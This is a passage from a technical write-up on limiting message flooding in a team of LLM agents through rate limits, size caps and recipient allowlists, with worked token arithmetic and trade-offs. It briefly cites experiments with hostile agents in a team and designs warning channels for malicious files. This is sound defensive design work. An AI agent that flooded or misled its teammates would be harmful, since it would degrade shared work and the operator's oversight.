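The number of tokens per minute that one sender makes others read is still messages per minute × tokens per message × recipients. The rate limit caps the first factor, the size cap the second, and the allowlist the third. The table applies this formula to one agent in the team of twenty, leaving out the opening burst that a token bucket allows.

| Situation | Calculation | Reading imposed on others (tokens a minute) |
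|---|---|---|
| Original flood, no limits | 60 × 300 × 19 | 342,000 |
| Rate limit only, very long messages | 2 × 50,000 × 19 | 1,900,000 |
| Rate limit and 1,000-token cap | 2 × 1,000 × 19 | 38,000 |
| Rate limit, cap and three recipients | 2 × 1,000 × 3 | 6,000 |

With a rate limit alone, long messages can cause more than five times as much reading as the original flood. The size cap reduces the maximum to a ninth of the flood, and the allowlist reduces it to less than a fiftieth. An agent that uses its whole allowance then imposes 6,000 tokens of reading a minute, about as much as one that posts normally to the full channel (1 × 300 × 19 = 5,700).

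The limits depend on one another. A size cap of 1,000 tokens doesn't stop a flooder from sending any number of messages if there is no rate limit. Without a size cap, two long messages a minute can still deliver 100,000 tokens to each of three recipients. When both limits are in place, adding an allowlist lowers the total number of tokens delivered, but each permitted recipient still receives 2,000 a minute.

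A burst briefly raises these figures. With the same token bucket as before, an agent can send seven messages in the first minute. Nineteen recipients would then read 133,000 tokens in total, and three would read 21,000.

Size caps and allowlists also limit each sender separately. If all twenty agents use their full allowance on the shared channel, each reader receives 19 × 2 × 1,000 = 38,000 tokens a minute, and its context window fills in a little over five minutes. That is faster than in the original flood, although every agent is obeying both limits. With three recipients per sender, spread evenly, each reader receives 6,000 tokens a minute and its window fills in 33 minutes. But if one agent is on every list, as an orchestrator usually is, it still receives 38,000 tokens a minute. The hub therefore needs to limit what each agent receives as well as what it sends.

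### What the team loses

Size caps make long evidence harder to share. A 1,000-token message holds around 700 words of English. An agent that needs to pass on an 18,000-token log has to summarise it, save it to a file, or send it in 18 parts over about six and a half minutes. Summarising can remove evidence just as truncation can, except that a model chooses what to leave out.

A cap also treats useful and useless text alike. *BANDMAS* (2026) argues that a message's length doesn't show whether its content will help the recipient. It proposes dividing messages into pieces and using a trained predictor to estimate how much each piece will contribute to the result. That could make better use of limited space, but the hub would have to interpret the messages, and a wrong prediction would drop evidence without the sender or the recipient knowing.

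Allowlists block helpful messages that nobody planned for. In NanoClaw's default layout, a helper that notices an error in another helper's work has to tell the agent that created them both and rely on it to pass the warning on. If that agent's context window is full or its container has stopped, the warning never reaches the other helper. The operator could allow the two helpers to message each other, but only after learning that they needed to.

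One experiment suggests that the loss can be small. *TodyComm* (2026) describes a method that adjusts who talks to whom in a team of six agents from round to round. Limiting each agent to one or two senders or recipients kept accuracy the same or improved it, and always used fewer tokens. But two to four of the six agents were hostile, so cutting links also removed bad messages. A team of honest agents would gain less from these limits, and an operator's fixed list can't adjust between rounds as this method does.

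A short list of allowed recipients does the most harm when a warning must reach many agents. An agent that discovers a malicious file may need to tell all nineteen others, but can message only three directly. Relaying the warning to everyone takes at least three steps, and any agent along the way may delay, shorten or misunderstand it.

The hub could exempt the separate warnings described earlier, which each agent can send once every ten minutes, from the list of recipients. With a cap of 100 tokens per warning, each reader would receive at most 190 extra tokens a minute, even if all twenty agents used their full allowance. One hundred tokens is about 70 words, enough to identify the file and say where to find the evidence.
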